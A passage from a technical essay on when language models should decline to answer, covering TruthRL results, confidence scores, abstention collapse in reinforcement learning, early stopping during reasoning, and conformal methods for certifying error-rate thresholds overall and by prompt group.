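where r₀ is the base error rate of the starting model and c is the answer rate. A is the number of errors corrected, minus the number of right answers spoiled, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

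For the 1,000 invented prompts, the base error rate is 16%. Declining all 100 obscure-fact prompts withholds 70 wrong answers, so D is 0.7. The formula gives 0.178 − 0 − 0.078, the same 10% as before. If training also fixed nine wrong answers among the 900 that remain, A would be 0.01 and risk would fall to 9%. Risk could also fall to 9% without any fixes if the assistant chose better which 100 prompts to decline and withheld 79 wrong answers instead of 70, so the risk figure alone doesn't show which improvement occurred.

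Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, the training method that scores right answers, abstentions and errors separately. They used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) and three sets of short factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), which the models had to answer from memory. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and question set. The figure for random choice is the average base error rate, calculated from their other results.

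| How the system chose what to decline | Share of declined questions the starting model got wrong |
|---|---|
| At random | about 55% |
| Token probability | 59.47% |
| P(True) | 74.84% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.64% |
| TruthRL | 84.29% |

Semantic entropy did slightly better than TruthRL in six of the nine combinations and slightly worse in three. Token probability was barely better than chance, so a researcher who compared TruthRL only with that score would overestimate how much training had taught the models about when to abstain.

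TruthRL still had the lower risk, 26.9% against 31.3%, because its models gave better answers. Answering ability improved in all nine combinations, by an average of 5.07 percentage points. Although TruthRL was intended to teach abstention, its advantage over a good threshold came from this improvement, which any training for accuracy might provide.

Zhang and colleagues trained each model purely for accuracy, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and only then added a confidence score and a threshold. With a probe as the score, this two-stage method had a mean risk 1.49 points below TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, which paired each of the nine combinations with three versions of TruthRL's reward. With semantic entropy as the score, the mean advantage was only 0.17 points.

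The average advantage over TruthRL comes entirely from one of the three models. On Qwen3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, the method with a probe had a risk 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models, its risk was 0.30 points higher on average, so the overall result is closer to a tie than a victory. A tie is enough for the second view, since the two-stage method also lets the developer change the answer rate. Its lead over two other ways of training abstention was much larger, at 8.1 points for R-Tuning and 9.4 for the newer UCPO. Even a threshold on the original model, with no accuracy training, had a lower mean risk than either of them.

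The accuracy training raised accuracy everywhere, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made Llama's own confidence signals considerably worse at ranking answers. Probes were less affected because the team fitted a new one after training. A developer who updates a model should therefore expect to redo its confidence score.

These results come from small models recalling short facts, with a separate training run for each question set. The study doesn't cover coding, writing or conversation, all of which a commercial assistant handles with one much larger model. But it does establish a fair test for any new method of training abstention, which has to beat an accurate model with a good threshold at the same answer rate.

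### Why trained answer rates barely move

A developer who wants a different answer rate from TruthRL could, in principle, retrain the model with a different reward for declining. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a reward of −0.5 for declining should lead an ideal model to answer whenever it is more than 25% sure. Rewards of 0 and 0.5 raise that threshold to 50% and 75%. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA with each reward, the models answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the questions. The answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. On PopQA, the same model even answered slightly more often when the reward for declining was highest.

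In a finer test, Qwen2.5 models answered nearly everything when declining scored −1, the same as an error. Raising the score for declining to −0.9 should matter only for answers with less than a 5% chance of being right, but the answer rate dropped abruptly, and raising the score further made little consistent difference. An external filter gives only partial control over such a model. It can withhold more answers, but it can't recover answers to questions the model declined, because the model never wrote any.

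Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found similar rigidity in Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model. They used reinforcement learning to train it to follow a confidence threshold stated in the question. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered its answer rate on TriviaQA by only about two percentage points. They also trained a separate selector to judge the answers of the original, unmodified model. With the selector, the same change in threshold lowered the answer rate from about 41% to 21%.

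*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for at least some of this. If a model answers with probability a, reinforcement learning changes its tendency to answer in steps proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.01 when a is 1%. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model near its original behaviour, but the correction from this penalty contains the same factor. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points, the model begins to answer less, and both the reward for right answers and the penalty then have less and less effect. The model can also stop answering easy questions, because its tendency to answer them is partly the same tendency that training suppressed on the hard ones.

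They produced this collapse in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions that it could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run that differed only in having no reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a larger model collapsed just as quickly, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered.

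Another of their results fits the TruthRL experiments more closely. Popular training methods sample a group of responses to each question and rescale their rewards by the spread within the group. Suppose four out of five responses decline and one is wrong. After rescaling, the wrong answer gets a score of −2 whether the penalty was mild or severe, because a larger penalty also widens the spread. If the one answer is right instead, it gets +2. On questions that the model usually declines, training therefore pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever threshold the designer intended. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with groups of five and this kind of rescaling, which may be why the reward for declining mattered so little.

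Neither result is a complete explanation. After training, the TruthRL models still answered between 19% and 92% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. Che and colleagues built their training data to meet the conditions for collapse, and they had the model choose between answering and declining with its first token, which is simpler than how an assistant declines in conversation. Their remedy still supports the second view. They required the model to answer every question, trained it to report its confidence as well, and applied the threshold only afterwards. With the small model, the answer rate rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

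### What an outside score costs

Supporters of the first view can reply that a model trained to abstain needs nothing else when it is in use. It can write "I don't know" in a few tokens and stop, whereas selective answering has to generate a complete answer before discarding it.

The best confidence scores can add much more computation. Semantic entropy typically takes ten further answers per question, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) considers impractical in many cases. Its statistical method achieves the same performance with 41% fewer samples, or about six instead of ten. Reasoning models add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues allowed Qwen3 up to 2,048 tokens per response, so ten extra samples could use some 20,000 tokens to check an answer a few words long. Probes avoid nearly all of this, and the two-stage method did better with them, so computation is a serious objection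 mainly for developers who can't access the model's internals.

Scores also need graded examples for a threshold to be meaningful. Terven and colleagues first used the raw P(True) scores, showing an answer only when its score was above the requested 65% or 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, this answered 71.0% of TriviaQA questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. They then used 500 graded answers to convert the scores into realistic probabilities. The answer rate fell to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%, although the ranking of the answers had not changed. The selector, trained on 8,000 graded answers, answered more questions (30.9%) than the converted scores did, with a lower error rate (14.5%).

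Grades from one source may not suit another. When the team applied the same selector to Natural Questions without adjusting it, 43.0% of its answers were marked wrong, and declining every question would have scored better. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably correct but worded unexpectedly, since a partial human review found many such cases. The review did not establish that using the selector was better than declining everything.

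Training a model to abstain also requires a person or program to grade its answers, so the need for labels is a weaker argument for the first view than it seems. TruthRL's training used thousands of questions with known answers. But selective answering needs new labels whenever the model changes or the developer wants to check the threshold on a new kind of question. The statistical guarantees for the threshold discussed under the third view also depend on such labels.

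Long answers are harder to handle because a biography may contain 20 true statements and one invented one, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. Their test covered 21 people and 150 claims, so an average biography had about seven claims and required at least 21 additional answers. This method can identify a doubtful sentence, which an assistant could then remove or flag. But it assumes the text consists of claims that are true or false. A cover letter can be bad without containing any false statement, and the scores described here are little help in detecting that.

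### Stopping part-way through an answer

A more direct way to avoid finishing answers that are likely to be wrong is to check confidence while the model is still reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, attach a small probe to the model and read it at every token. The probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct, and the program applies Chow's rule each time, halting the model if the estimate is below the value of declining. If declining is worth 0.3 of a right answer, the model can continue when the estimate is 60%, but the program stops it if an algebra mistake lowers the estimate to 20%.

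To train the probe, they let the model finish many problems and labelled every position in each solution by whether the final answer was right. They proved that if the estimates were perfect, stopping this way would do at least as well on average as letting the model finish or deciding once before it started. It can do worse than a single check at a later point, because a model that isn't stopped early may write "wait", find its mistake and reach the right answer.

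They tested the method with two small models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). Phi-3 solves only 16% of the competition problems. When the program stopped 90% of Phi-3's attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best simpler method. For Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy on the same problems rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best simpler method. On the school problems, which both models mostly solve, stopping 10% of attempts raised accuracy from about 88% to 92%.

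At such low answer rates, accuracy is high, but the program discards most of the problems that the model can solve. Out of 100 competition problems, Phi-3 would answer ten and get about six right, whereas it would have solved 16 if it had finished them all.

Deciding before the model writes anything saves the most computation, since the model produces no tokens for a declined question. Davidov and colleagues kept 63% to 86% of those savings when they stopped 10% of attempts, and 92% to 95% when they stopped 90%. On average, the stops came in the first half of the solution. The simpler methods in these comparisons decided before the model started or at one fixed early point, so the results don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by stopping early instead of scoring the finished answer. Davidov and colleagues' method also suits mathematics unusually well, because a program can grade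 thousands of finished solutions to train the probe, and a long attempt offers many chances to stop. Stopping early saves little computation when an assistant answers a question about a deputy mayor in a single line.

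## Third view: certify the threshold on labelled examples

Developers can change an outside threshold at any time, but they still have to choose its value. Supporters of the third view want them to use a procedure with a mathematical guarantee, such as 90% confidence that no more than 10% of the answers shown are wrong. The obvious method is to grade a sample of answers, try several thresholds, and keep the lowest one at which the error rate looks acceptable. Supporters of the third view regard this as a guess, because the error rate in a sample can be well below the rate that users will experience.

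Suppose a developer grades 50 answers above some threshold and finds four errors, or 8%. If the true error rate were 15%, a sample of 50 would still contain four or fewer errors about 11% of the time. Comparing many thresholds makes the problem worse, because the one with the best results often did well by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026) add in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* that confidence scores are only rules of thumb, so neither intuition nor measured accuracy guarantees anything about the answers a system returns.

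It is less clear how much harm uncertified thresholds do. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found that common rules of thumb for abstaining missed their risk targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. That is not obviously worse than the 10% failure rate a 90% guarantee allows, though the certified thresholds in the same tests failed much less often than that. Without a guarantee, a developer also cannot know the failure rate in advance.

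### Split conformal prediction

The guarantees come from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades. Its main assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the labelled examples and the new one would not change their joint distribution. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data or the quality of the model.

Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, since the fifth card is as likely to be the ace of spades as the first. They are not independent, because a dealt card can't appear again, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. An assistant's prompts are exchangeable if a developer draws 1,001 of them at random from the same month's traffic, grades 1,000, and treats the last as the new prompt. The assumption fails if the graded prompts are trivia questions and the new one asks for help with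 a script.

Suppose a program forwards customer messages to one of 20 departments, and its developer wants a shortlist that contains the right department 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled messages that the model did not train on.
2. Give each message a score for how badly the right department fits the model's prediction, such as one minus the probability the model gave to that department.
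3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. With 50 messages and α = 0.1, this is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the developer takes the 46th score.
4. For a new message, list every department whose score is no higher than this cut-off.

The right department for the new message also has a score, although nobody knows which department that is. Because the messages are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the other 50, ignoring ties. The chance that it is no higher than the 46th score is therefore 46/51, or 90.2%. The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because the new message has to be counted too. Using the 45th score would give only 88.2%.

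*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states the standard result that the probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the procedure isn't needlessly cautious. A bad model makes the shortlists long but does not break the guarantee. A sample of eight messages is too small, because the formula requires the ninth score, which doesn't exist.

Shortlists work much better for a program with 20 possible outputs than for a chatbot. A chatbot's right answer can have countless wordings, so a program can't score them all, and most users want one answer instead of a list. Researchers have therefore kept the labelled sample and the assumption of exchangeability but changed the guarantee.

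### Scanning from strict to lax

For an assistant that either answers or declines, the natural quantity to guarantee is risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. Kotte does this by starting with the strictest threshold, which lets through only the most confident answers, and lowering it step by step. At each step, the program calculates an upper confidence bound, which the true risk is unlikely to exceed. The scan stops the first time the bound exceeds the target, and the developer uses the last threshold that passed.

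The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

bound = measured error rate + √(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of graded answers above the threshold, δ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts, and the logarithm is natural. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and log(2/δ) is about 3. Here is an invented scan with a target of 10%.

| Threshold | Answers above it | Wrong | Measured error rate | Bound | Result |
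|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 8.1% | pass |
| 0.8 | 700 | 21 | 3% | 7.6% | pass |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 9.9% | pass |
| 0.6 | 1,200 | 96 | 8% | 11.5% | fail, so stop |

The scan certifies 0.7. A developer who relied on the measured error rate alone would have accepted 0.6 as well, since 8% is below the target. The bound also depends on the sample size. If only 400 graded answers had been above 0.7, with the same 6% error rate, the bound would have been 12.1% and the threshold would have failed.

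That failure would be partly due to Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and ignores how rare the errors are. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which Dong and Shinnou prefer for small samples, uses the exact probabilities for right-or-wrong outcomes. With 24 errors in 400 answers, it gives about 7.8% at the same confidence, which passes comfortably.

The scan has to stop at the first failure because each test has some chance of passing a bad threshold, meaning one whose true risk exceeds the target. A program that tested 200 bad thresholds and kept any that passed would probably keep at least one. Stopping at the first failure means the scan can't certify any bad threshold unless the strictest bad one passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The 10% limit therefore applies to the whole scan as well as to a single test, even if risk rises and falls unpredictably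 as the threshold changes.

Dong and Shinnou don't need an order because they divide the permitted failure rate among the thresholds. With 200 thresholds, each gets a failure rate of 0.05% instead of 10%, and the developer keeps the most lenient one that passes. Their Hoeffding bound for 60 errors in 1,000 answers would be 12.2%, so the threshold of 0.7 would fail. The algorithm in their paper leaves out this division and tests every observed score at the full failure rate, which doesn't match their theorem. Kotte also reports that an earlier version of the study's code searched all the thresholds without the stopping rule. These corrections are evidently easy to forget, and a developer who omits them has no guarantee.

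The scan's weakness is that it starts at the highest threshold, where there is the least evidence. Suppose the invented sample also had a threshold of 0.95, with 100 answers above it and no errors. The Hoeffding bound there is 12.2%, so the scan would stop immediately and certify nothing, even though 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would all have passed. For a 10% target, the first threshold must let through at least 150 answers, even if all are right. A developer can choose the starting point by counting how many answers exceed each threshold, but not by looking at their grades.

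### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used conformal methods to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". The model writes an answer and ten alternatives, then judges how many of the alternatives agree with the answer. If too few agree, the assistant declines. To set the threshold, a program takes the laxest one for which

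(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 10% target, the threshold may let through up to 99 errors.

Adding one error is a far smaller correction than Hoeffding's, partly because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the labelled samples a developer might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample can miss the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high confidence for the particular sample drawn.

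The more important difference is that n includes the prompts the assistant declines. Suppose it answers only 100 of 1,000 prompts and gets 60 of those wrong. Its error rate by this measure is 6%, which meets a 10% target, although most of the answers users read are false. The method counts declined prompts because its proof relies on the fact that raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers. The share of wrong answers among those given can go up or down as the threshold rises.

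They tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them during the day. With a 10% target error rate and 3,200 labelled examples, the assistant declined 11.7% of the puzzles and gave wrong answers to 8.2%. When they replaced the agreement score with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, the guarantee still held and the error rate was almost the same, but the assistant declined 21.9%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well.

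In the same experiment, the correction made practically no difference with 3,200 labels, since an uncorrected threshold based on agreement also declined 11.7% of the puzzles. With only 15 labels, the corrected threshold declined about half of the puzzles on average, compared with 18% for the uncorrected one, and the results varied widely from sample to sample.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that a developer can already see how often an assistant answers, so the useful guarantee is about correctness when it does answer. In their method, the developer chooses an answer rate, and a formula gives a minimum for the share of answers that are right:

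share right ≥ (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / answer rate,

with small corrections for sample size. Suppose an assistant is right on 84% of prompts overall. If it answers 90% of them and keeps 810 of every 840 right answers, the formula gives a minimum of about 90%.

This is the right quantity, but the guarantee can fail because the formula treats the accuracy measured on the labelled sample as exact. In a sample of 100, a measured accuracy of 84% has a standard error of almost four percentage points. If the true accuracy were 80%, the supposed minimum would be about four points too high. Xu and colleagues also developed a confidence score that estimates how much the model's stored knowledge shaped its answer. With this score, 75% of the answers given were right, on average, across six datasets.

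### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, scored each claim in a long answer separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did, but they also set a certified threshold for removing doubtful claims. In their main version, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then writes five alternative answers and scores each claim from 0 to 5 by counting how many of the alternatives contain it.

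Suppose a graded biography has two false claims, with scores of 3 and 1. The lowest threshold that removes both is just above 3. The developer finds this threshold for every graded biography, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and applies the rank formula. With 50 biographies and a target of 80%, the rank is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, which rounds up to 41, so the 41st value becomes the threshold for new biographies. By the same argument as for the customer messages, there is at least an 80% chance that every claim left in a new biography is true.

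Mohri and Hashimoto graded GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Before filtering, only about 30% of its biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to 80% but removed about half of the claims. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, kept his work for *The Globe and Mail* and his university teaching but lost his birth date and his award nominations. On real questions typed into Google, filtering could raise the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points while removing a quarter of the claims. Mathematics solutions improved by a similar amount and lost only about a tenth of their claims.

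The samples were small, and the target applies only on average. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly set the threshold on half of each dataset and checked it on the other half, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. They also warn that the threshold may be so high that the answer is left uninformative or empty.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, consider this a serious flaw in how researchers evaluate the method. If filtering empties 40 of 100 answers and 50 of the remaining 60 are entirely correct, the usual measure gives 90% factuality, although only 83% of the non-empty answers are correct. Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers survive, how many of the survivors are correct, and whether enough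 is left to answer the question. When they tested filtering on models given relevant reference texts, it often left answers too empty to be useful at high factuality targets. They also found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Removing individual claims works badly for reasoning, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, instead keep the steps before the first suspicious one and withhold the rest. In one of their examples, a boy has 90 cards, loses eight and buys 14. The model leaves out the lost cards and calculates a total of 104. A separate program gives that step a much higher risk score than the two before it, so the method keeps only those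 two. A second attempt continues from them and reaches the right answer.

They set the threshold with the same "add one error" rule as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, so the chance that the part kept contains an error is at most α. With α set to 5%, the method kept 97.2% of the steps in arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% when the assistant had to accept or reject whole solutions. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 81.6% and 77.9%, but the uncertainty was large enough that this difference may be noise.

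### The abstention floor

However good the score and the statistics, an assistant with too many errors must decline a minimum share of prompts to meet its target. Suppose its base error rate is μ, its target is α, and it answers a share a of prompts. It declines 1 − a of them, and at best every declined prompt would have produced an error. The errors that remain are therefore at least μ − (1 − a) of all prompts. To meet the target, they can be at most αa. So

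μ − (1 − a) ≤ αa,

which rearranges to

share declined ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

For the 1,000 invented prompts, μ is 16%. For a 10% target, the floor is 0.06/0.9, or 6.7%. If the assistant declined 67 prompts that it would have got wrong, it would make 93 errors in 933 answers, just under 10%. Declining all the obscure facts also meets the target, but it means declining 100 prompts. At a 5% target, the floor rises to 11.6%.

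Only a more accurate model can lower the floor. A better confidence score can bring the assistant closer to it, but a larger labelled sample can't lower it either. Kotte proves a slightly higher floor for tasks with partial credit. If no answer can lose more than M of the available mark, the denominator becomes M − α, because declining a bad answer then removes less error.

The calculation takes a minute and needs only an estimate of the base error rate, so it makes sense to do it first. If a model gets 40% of medical questions wrong and a hospital wants at most 5% of the answers it gives to be wrong, the assistant must decline at least 37% of the questions. The hospital may then decide that it needs a different model.

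### What could be certified in practice

Kotte's preprint tests how often certification succeeds. It covers six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. Three datasets involve finding names in text, two contain factual questions, two contain multiple-choice exam questions, and one involves extracting data into JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Combining the models and datasets with up to six confidence scores and four strict targets, from 5% to 20%, gives 716 configurations. For each, Kotte used 60% of the examples to look for a threshold at 90% confidence and the other 40% to check it.

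The study compares three upper bounds. Unlike Hoeffding's bound, the empirical Bernstein bound accounts for how much the errors vary, so it is usually tighter when nearly every answer is right. The third bound is based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and bets, one graded answer at a time, that the error rate is below 10%. At the largest stake that Kotte allows, each right answer adds 5% to the gambler's money and each wrong one takes away 45%. If the true error rate is 10% or higher, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten, so reaching $10 is enough to certify the threshold with 90% confidence.

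The last column of the table follows from the formulas and gives the smallest number of answers that could meet a 10% target if none were wrong.

| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Of 88 with low variance | Of 628 with high variance | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 47 | 4 | 150 |
| Bernstein | 72 | 65 | 7 | 71 |
| Betting | 80 | 72 | 8 | 49 |

Even the best bound certified only 11% of the configurations. In the main run, no certified threshold exceeded its target on the test examples. Over five splits of the data, each of the three methods had one failure, out of 261, 361 and 409 certificates respectively. The guarantee allows a 10% failure rate, and the actual rate was well under 1%, so it is quite conservative and probably rejected many thresholds that were fine.

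The floor explains most of the other rejections. Averaged over the five smaller models, the base error rate was 3.3% for JSON extraction but between 33% and 80% for the other seven datasets. To reduce that to 10% on those seven, even a perfect selector would have to decline 26% to 78% of examples. JSON extraction needed no abstention because the models were already accurate enough. Most of the certificates therefore seem to confirm that a model could safely answer everything, which is useful to know but isn't what a developer wants from selective prediction.

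Small samples also explain some of the failures. The JSON dataset has 600 examples, of which 360 were available for setting the threshold. With 360 answers, the Hoeffding margin alone is 6.5 percentage points, so the bound could not certify a 5% target even for a model that made no mistakes. Kotte's scan can also start at a threshold with only 20 answers above it, where the margin is 27 points. Some configurations may have failed at the first step even though a lower threshold would have passed.

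Looser targets helped somewhat. When Kotte allowed an error rate of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the configurations for finding names, 19% for exam questions and 13% for factual questions. Kotte suggests such targets could help sort cases before a person reviews them. This is plausible, but few people would want an assistant with a certified error rate of 40%.

The study tests structured tasks with answers that a program can grade, not open conversation. Its largest model is also much weaker than the best commercial models, which would have lower base error rates and therefore lower floors.

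### What the certificate covers

A certified risk of 10% is still an average over all the answers given, so programmers may see twice as many errors, as in the invented example. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) distinguishes this pooled guarantee from one that holds within each group of prompts, which supporters of the fourth view want.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any single answer. In the invented scan, 300 answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, and 39 of them (13%) were wrong. All 300 were still above the certified threshold, because the more confident answers brought the average error rate down. Someone who receives one of these answers can't conclude that it is 90% likely to be right. Better statistics can't fully solve this, because *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty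 Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that a coverage guarantee for each individual input is impossible if the data could follow any continuous distribution.

Exchangeability must also hold, but an assistant's users may make requests that differ from those in the labelled sample. Kotte found that certified thresholds usually missed their targets when applied to a different dataset.

Finally, the certified error rate depends on which answers the grader marks as wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their automatic graders by hand on 100 examples from each dataset. Word matching made no mistakes on TriviaQA's short answers but made 13 on Temporal Sequences, where answers can be long. For that dataset, they switched to a language model as the grader and adjusted it until it made four mistakes. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points higher than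 the measured one, so a certified 10% might be 15%.

Graders can also disagree about which claims count as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims as factual, and they did the grading themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by paid crowd-workers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) accepts only claims that the checker marks as supported, so a true but irrelevant claim counts as an error. The two methods' 90% certificates are therefore not comparable. The problem is worse for much of what people ask a general-purpose assistant to do. Two careful editors may disagree about whether a rewritten email is good, and a certificate based on one editor's grades would mean little to a user who agrees with the other.

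## Fourth view: set thresholds by group and keep updating them

Supporters of the fourth view accept the statistical methods for certifying a threshold but object to using one threshold for every prompt. They want it to vary by task, user group or date. A guarantee that pools all prompts can hide very different error rates between tasks or groups, and it stops holding when the mix of prompts changes.

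Suppose a single threshold lets the assistant answer 920 of the 1,000 invented prompts. The next month, a quiz app adopts the assistant. Out of every 1,000 prompts, those about obscure facts rise from 100 to 400, and everyday tasks fall from 600 to 300. The model and the threshold stay the same.

| Kind of prompt | Answered, first month | Wrong | Answered, second month | Wrong | Error rate in both months |
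|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 600 | 30 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Mathematics or coding | 280 | 42 | 280 | 42 | 15% |
| Obscure facts | 40 | 20 | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| All | 920 | 92 | 740 | 137 | 10%, then 18.5% |

In the first month, the assistant meets a 10% target exactly, even though half its answers about obscure facts are wrong. In the second month, it misses the target badly, even though its accuracy has not fallen on any kind of prompt.

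### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to certify each group separately. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces this idea to Vovk and colleagues, who introduced it in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter's grids of rectangles. It works as follows:

1. Divide prompts into groups that do not overlap, such as the three in the table.
2. Sort the labelled sample into the same groups.
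3. Find a threshold for each group from that group's labels alone, by split conformal prediction or by scanning from strict to lax.
4. When a new prompt arrives, identify its group and apply that group's threshold.

The labelled and new prompts now have to be exchangeable only within each group. The quiz app would therefore break none of the three guarantees, as long as its questions resembled the questions about obscure facts in the labelled sample.

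This protection requires the assistant to decline more prompts. The abstention floor from the third view, (μ − α)/(1 − α), now applies to each group. For a 10% target, the floor is zero for everyday tasks, 11.1% (33.3 prompts) for mathematics and coding, and 66.7% (66.7 prompts) for obscure facts. The assistant must decline at least 100 prompts in total (101 after rounding each group up to whole prompts), compared with 67 for the pooled target.

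| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Fewest declined | Errors left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 600 | 0 | 30 | 5.0% |
| Mathematics or coding | 300 | 34 | 26 | 9.8% |
| Obscure facts | 100 | 67 | 3 | 9.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 101 | 59 | 6.6% |

An assistant could meet the pooled target by declining only 67 questions about obscure facts, but programmers would still see errors 20% of the time. Protecting them requires declining 34 more prompts. Equalizing error rates also makes answer rates unequal, since the assistant answers every everyday prompt but only a third of the questions about obscure facts.

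These minimums assume a score that separates every wrong answer from the right ones. If the score depended only on the kind of task, the assistant would have to decline all 400 prompts about mathematics, coding and obscure facts, including 270 it would have answered correctly. Every prompt within each of those groups would have the same score, so no threshold could reduce the group's error rate.

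Certifying each group separately also takes more labels. If 6% of a group's graded answers are wrong, the developer needs about 940 graded answers to bring the Hoeffding bound below 10%. Three such groups need about 2,800 in total. To have the same confidence that all three certificates hold, the developer needs about 1,280 per group.

Obscure facts, the rarest and hardest group, require the most data. The assistant can answer at most 32% of these prompts if its error rate on them is to fall to 6%, so getting 940 answers takes about 2,900 graded prompts. Obscure facts are a tenth of the traffic, so a random sample would have to contain about 29,000 prompts. Much of this requirement comes from using the Hoeffding bound, though. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, fewer than 200 answers could be enough to certify the same 6%, so setting thresholds for a few broad groups is practical.

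The assistant also has to recognise the group from the prompt, before anyone knows whether the answer is right, so a developer can't set up a group for questions the model will get wrong. Even sensible groups can be hard to separate, because a question about a mayor may be easy or nearly impossible depending on the town. Suppose a program misclassifies ten questions about obscure facts as everyday tasks. The assistant answers all ten and gets about seven wrong, but the error rate for everyday tasks rises only from 5% to 6.1%. The certificate for everyday tasks still holds, but it doesn't limit the error rate on those ten questions.

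### Reweighting the labelled sample

When only the mix of prompts has changed, the developer can reuse the old labels by reweighting them. In the quiz-app example, everyday tasks are half as common as before and obscure facts four times as common, so each labelled everyday task gets a weight of 0.5 and each obscure fact a weight of 4. Mathematics and coding keep a weight of 1. The weighted sample contains 137 errors in 740 answers, the same as the second month's results. The developer could therefore find the problem and raise the threshold without grading any new answers.

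*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a guarantee. Its method weights each of the n labelled scores, and the new prompt's unknown score, by how common that kind of prompt is in the new data relative to the old, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction weights them all equally. It treats the unknown score as infinitely bad, then takes the lowest cut-off with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. With correct weights, the resulting set of answers contains the right one at least 90% of the time.

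They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, averaging over 5,000 random splits of the data. With a 90% target, ordinary prediction intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on similar data. The rate fell to 82.2% when the team made some kinds of wing section more common in the test data, and using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%. The results varied more from split to split than without the shift, because a few heavily weighted examples strongly influenced them.

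A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). In the quiz-app example, it is 1,000² / 2,050, or about 490, so reweighting cuts the effective size of the labelled sample by about half.

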